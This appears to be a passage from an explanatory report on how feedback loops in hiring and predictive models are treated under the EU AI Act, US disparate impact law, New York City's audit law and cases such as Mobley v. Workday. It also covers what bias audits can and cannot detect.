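The imaginary company refits its model once a year. Lawyers could read "continue to learn" as covering only online learning, in which a model updates itself as each new case arrives. *Robustness and Cybersecurity* takes this view, and *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, supports it by describing continued learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". That description does not clearly cover a developer who refits a model by hand and releases a new version.

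The broader reading is based on the rule's purpose. Retraining a model every year on its own decisions creates the same loop as retraining it automatically every night, only more slowly. The aai-institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a compliance guide, uses a hiring system retrained on its own output as its example of a feedback loop under the Act. The broader reading makes better sense of the rule, but the narrower one is closer to the wording of the recital, and the question remains open.

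If yearly retraining is not continued learning, it might be a "substantial modification", which requires a new conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the high-risk requirements). *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives the example of a personnel department that retrains a hiring model on the latest twelve months of applications. This may slightly shift the model's performance across demographic groups. CERRE does not settle whether the retraining is a substantial modification, and asks regulators for guidance. The answer also affects who is responsible, because an employer that substantially modifies a vendor's system becomes its provider, with all of a provider's duties.

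Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, changes to a system that continues to learn are not substantial modifications, and so do not require a new assessment, if the provider determined and documented them at the first assessment. A provider that relies on this exemption for its yearly refits can hardly deny that the system continues to learn, so it should also have to meet Article 15(4). But the Act's general definition of a substantial modification also excludes planned changes, so a provider might argue that its refits are planned maintenance and that neither rule applies.

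### Bias in the training data

Article 10 applies earlier in the cycle, whether or not a system keeps learning. The European Commission's version, *Article 10*, requires providers to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", and to take appropriate measures against them. Recital 67 states that bias can come from historical data or arise once a system is in use, and can gradually increase.

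Article 10 requires providers to have suitable practices for labelling and annotation, and to examine their assumptions about what the data measure. That examination should reveal when a developer has treated the cost of care as a measure of need. The duty to identify gaps in the data could extend to selective labels, since a lender's records contain no repayment history for the people it refused. However, the article does not expressly require a lender to fill that gap by making exploratory loans.

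In a thesis, Deman (2026) argues that the Act is a product-safety law suited to regulating bias as a technical fault, but that it leaves a gap around emergent bias, which arises after a system goes into use. Courts would still have to decide under existing equality law whether a biased system discriminates.

Checking for bias often requires sensitive data. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added Article 4a, which lets providers process data such as ethnicity or health when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The article extends the same permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems, but does not oblige them to look for bias. The organisation must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias, and must not let other parties access them. These conditions can make feedback loops harder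 to study, because a later check may have no earlier data to compare with and an outside auditor may have to rely on the organisation's own totals.

### When the European duties begin

Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The 2026 regulation, in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

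Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make theirs comply. A private employer could therefore install a hiring model in November 2027 and argue that yearly retraining changes the data but not the design. If regulators accept that argument, the exemption will cover the model even if retraining makes it more biased each year.

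Providers must also monitor their systems after release. The European Commission's *Recital 155* describes this as key to dealing with risks from systems that continue to learn. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the 2026 changes kept this duty, but the Commission will now issue guidance and a template, due by 2 September 2027, instead of a binding format.

### How disparate impact law applies to a model

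American law has no equivalent of Article 15(4). A claimant instead challenges the results of a hiring practice, whatever caused them. The Supreme Court accepted such claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, and Congress wrote them into the Civil Rights Act in 1991.

A woman rejected by the imaginary company would struggle to prove disparate treatment, because the model never sees an applicant's sex and nobody intended to exclude women. She could instead claim disparate impact by pointing to the model and the gap in invitation rates. The company would then have to show that the model is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

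A feedback loop can distort the company's defence. After a year of use, the model appears to predict success much better than it did at first, because the records now include invitations that the model issued. In these records, 77% of applicants without a career break have an invitation, compared with 23% of those with one. A court should ask for evidence from outside the loop, such as the job performance of people with and without a career break, but the company has hired nobody with a break since it began using the model.

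Discrimination law also protects only certain characteristics. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that an AI system can create new categories of people that do not correlate with any protected characteristic. If several vendors' models reject the same people everywhere because of how they play a computer game, those people may have no claim, even if each rejection makes the next more likely.

### The federal retreat

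The statute has not changed, but federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing its disparate impact provisions. In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 told agencies to give disparate impact the lowest priority they could. In September 2025, the Associated Press reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission would close its pending disparate impact cases. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion and the commission's vote to withdraw the four-fifths rule then removed the official measure of disparate impact, but employers can still be held liable for it.

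Disparate impact in hiring remains unlawful under the statute because agencies cannot repeal an act of Congress. Applicants can still sue after filing a charge with the commission and receiving a right-to-sue notice, but private claimants and the states now have to prove the disparate impact. A rejected applicant knows only their own result, whereas the commission can demand an employer's records before anyone goes to court.

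### California and New York City

California's rules on automated employment decisions took effect on 1 October 2025 under the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act. They apply the act's existing ban on discrimination, including discrimination through proxies, to automated systems, and they treat a vendor that screens applicants for an employer as the employer's agent. Employers must keep data from these systems for four years. When a court weighs a claim or a defence, it can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how recent and thorough the tests were, and how the employer responded to the results.

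These rules do not mention feedback loops, but four years of records could reveal one. The rules also address how recent a test was, which matters because a test from before the last retraining describes a model the employer no longer uses.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, race and combinations of the two. The law does not require ratios for age or disability, and it sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

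Few employers have published audit reports or notices telling applicants about a tool. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because the rules cover only tools that largely determine a decision. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools do, so an outsider can't distinguish an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

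Enforcement has also been weak. The city department responsible for it reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. In an audit of the department published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most important private case is against Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applicants. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, alleging discrimination because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026). Workday denies that its tools discriminate.

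In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its software. Without that ruling, an applicant might have to sue each employer separately, even though the same software had screened every application. In May 2025 she allowed the age discrimination claim to go ahead as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants over 40 could join.

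Workday then argued that California's civil rights law did not apply. The judge called this position "odd" because it would expose a Californian company to the laws of every other state and country, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. In June 2026 she let the California claims proceed (Morgan, 2026, *Lin lets California FEHA claims proceed in Workday Lawsuit*). *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) describes the ruling as a warning to HR departments.

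The June ruling decided which claims could continue, not whether the software is biased. The case could still produce valuable evidence, because claimants can ask a court to order disclosure of records that outside researchers could not obtain. But claimants need to prove only a disparity and its cause, so they have little reason to investigate whether the software's past decisions shaped its later ones.

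### What a single audit can show

An audit like New York's can show that a tool selected one group less often than another over a given period. The result depends on how the auditor groups the data. Pymetrics' overall ratios were acceptable, but many individual positions showed adverse impact. New York lets some employers rely on an audit that pools data from several companies, which can hide disparities in the same way.

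A single audit can't identify a feedback loop, because a loop is a change over time. Comparing audits from different years helps, but chance can easily hide a trend. Suppose an employer selects 500 of 1,000 applicants from one group and 450 of 1,000 from another, a ratio of 0.90. Given the margin of error, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.82 to 0.99. If the true ratio falls by 5% a year, two consecutive audits of this size will detect the fall only about one time in eight. Five annual audits will detect it about nine times in ten, but by then the ratio will have dropped to 0.73.

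Even a series of impact ratios does not always reveal a feedback loop. The imaginary company's ratio is the same every year, as it would be with a frozen model, so an auditor would notice the loop only by comparing the training data and scores of successive models. The ratio can also fail to show a loop that drives people away.

An auditor looking for a loop therefore needs more than a table of selection rates:

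- every version of the model, with the data used to train it
- a record of which labels came from decisions the model had influenced
- the features and scores of rejected applicants as well as successful ones
- the number of applicants from each group in each year
- results for some people whom the model did not select, such as a random sample

If the records show which decisions the model influenced, an auditor could test for a feedback loop by training one version of the model on all the records and another only on those the model had not influenced. If the first version is more biased, the model's own decisions are a likely reason, though the auditor would have to rule out changes in the applicants.

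Companies resist giving such access because the records contain personal data and trade secrets. Under the EU's 2026 regulation, equality bodies can partly get around this by asking the authority that supervises AI products for a company's documentation. The authority must obtain it from the company if necessary. But the documentation is of little use if the company never kept its old models.

### When the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol

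The simplest remedy is to stop using the system, as the Los Angeles Police Department did with PredPol in April 2020. Campaigners had opposed the software for years, but the police chief, Michel Moore, gave its cost as the reason, while the pandemic was straining the budget.

The Los Angeles Police Department replaced PredPol with a strategy called Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing. In 2021 the Guardian reported, using documents that campaigners had obtained, that the new strategy still used crime data to choose areas for police attention and shared many of the old one's flaws. The change may have made little difference, since the racial make-up of arrests in an earlier trial was similar whether officers followed PredPol's predictions or analysts' maps, and officers had seldom stayed long at the locations PredPol predicted.

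Withdrawing a model also leaves its records behind. Suppose the imaginary company scraps its model after two years, and unprejudiced new managers invite exactly half of the applicants with a career break and half of those without one. The old records contain 1,270 invitations for the 1,500 applicants without a break, which is 520 more than half. As fair decisions are added to the records, the overall invitation rate for this group moves closer to half but stays above it. If the company trains a new model on all its records ten years later, applicants without a break will still score above 0.5 and those with one will score below it, so the threshold will again exclude applicants with a break.

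Regulators can ban the use of a system and require the company to delete its data and algorithms. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security, after alleging that its system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters, particularly in Black and Asian neighbourhoods. The order also required Rite Aid to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them. Deletion prevents later models from inheriting the bias, but it also destroys evidence that auditors and claimants would need, so an independent body should take a secure copy first.

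### Whether strict rules protect biased people

Critics of strict rules argue that a model should be compared with the people who would otherwise decide, not with perfection. Suppose human recruiters select 60% of men and 40% of women for interview, a ratio of 0.67, and a model would select 60% and 45%, a ratio of 0.75. A rule that bans any model with a ratio below 0.8 would leave the decisions to the recruiters, and 25 more women out of every 500 would miss an interview. Amsterdam faced a similar choice when it returned to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased. Cowgill's hiring experiment also suggests that some models widen access.

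In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein argue that, with the right safeguards, algorithms make discrimination easier to detect because investigators can inspect the data and rerun the decision. Human decisions can be harder to examine because a manager can hide a motive or be unaware of it. If audits apply only to software, an employer can avoid them by returning to unrecorded human judgement.

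One reply is that the law need not favour human decisions. The Supreme Court held in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988) that disparate impact claims can also challenge managers' subjective judgements. New York City's audit requirement treats software more strictly, but the city could remove the difference by requiring large employers to publish impact ratios for all their hiring, whether people or software make the decisions.

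The stronger reply is that one vendor's model can affect applicants to more than a hundred employers, and it makes the same mistake every time. Recruiters are inconsistent, so they sometimes let in people they usually reject, which produces evidence against their own bias. A model that starts out fairer may also become less fair. If retraining lowered the ratio of 0.75 by 5% a year, the model would be worse than the recruiters by the third year. A regulator could therefore allow a model that is fairer than the people it replaces, on condition that the employer repeats the comparison after every retraining and still has people make some decisions without the model, to provide a basis for comparison.
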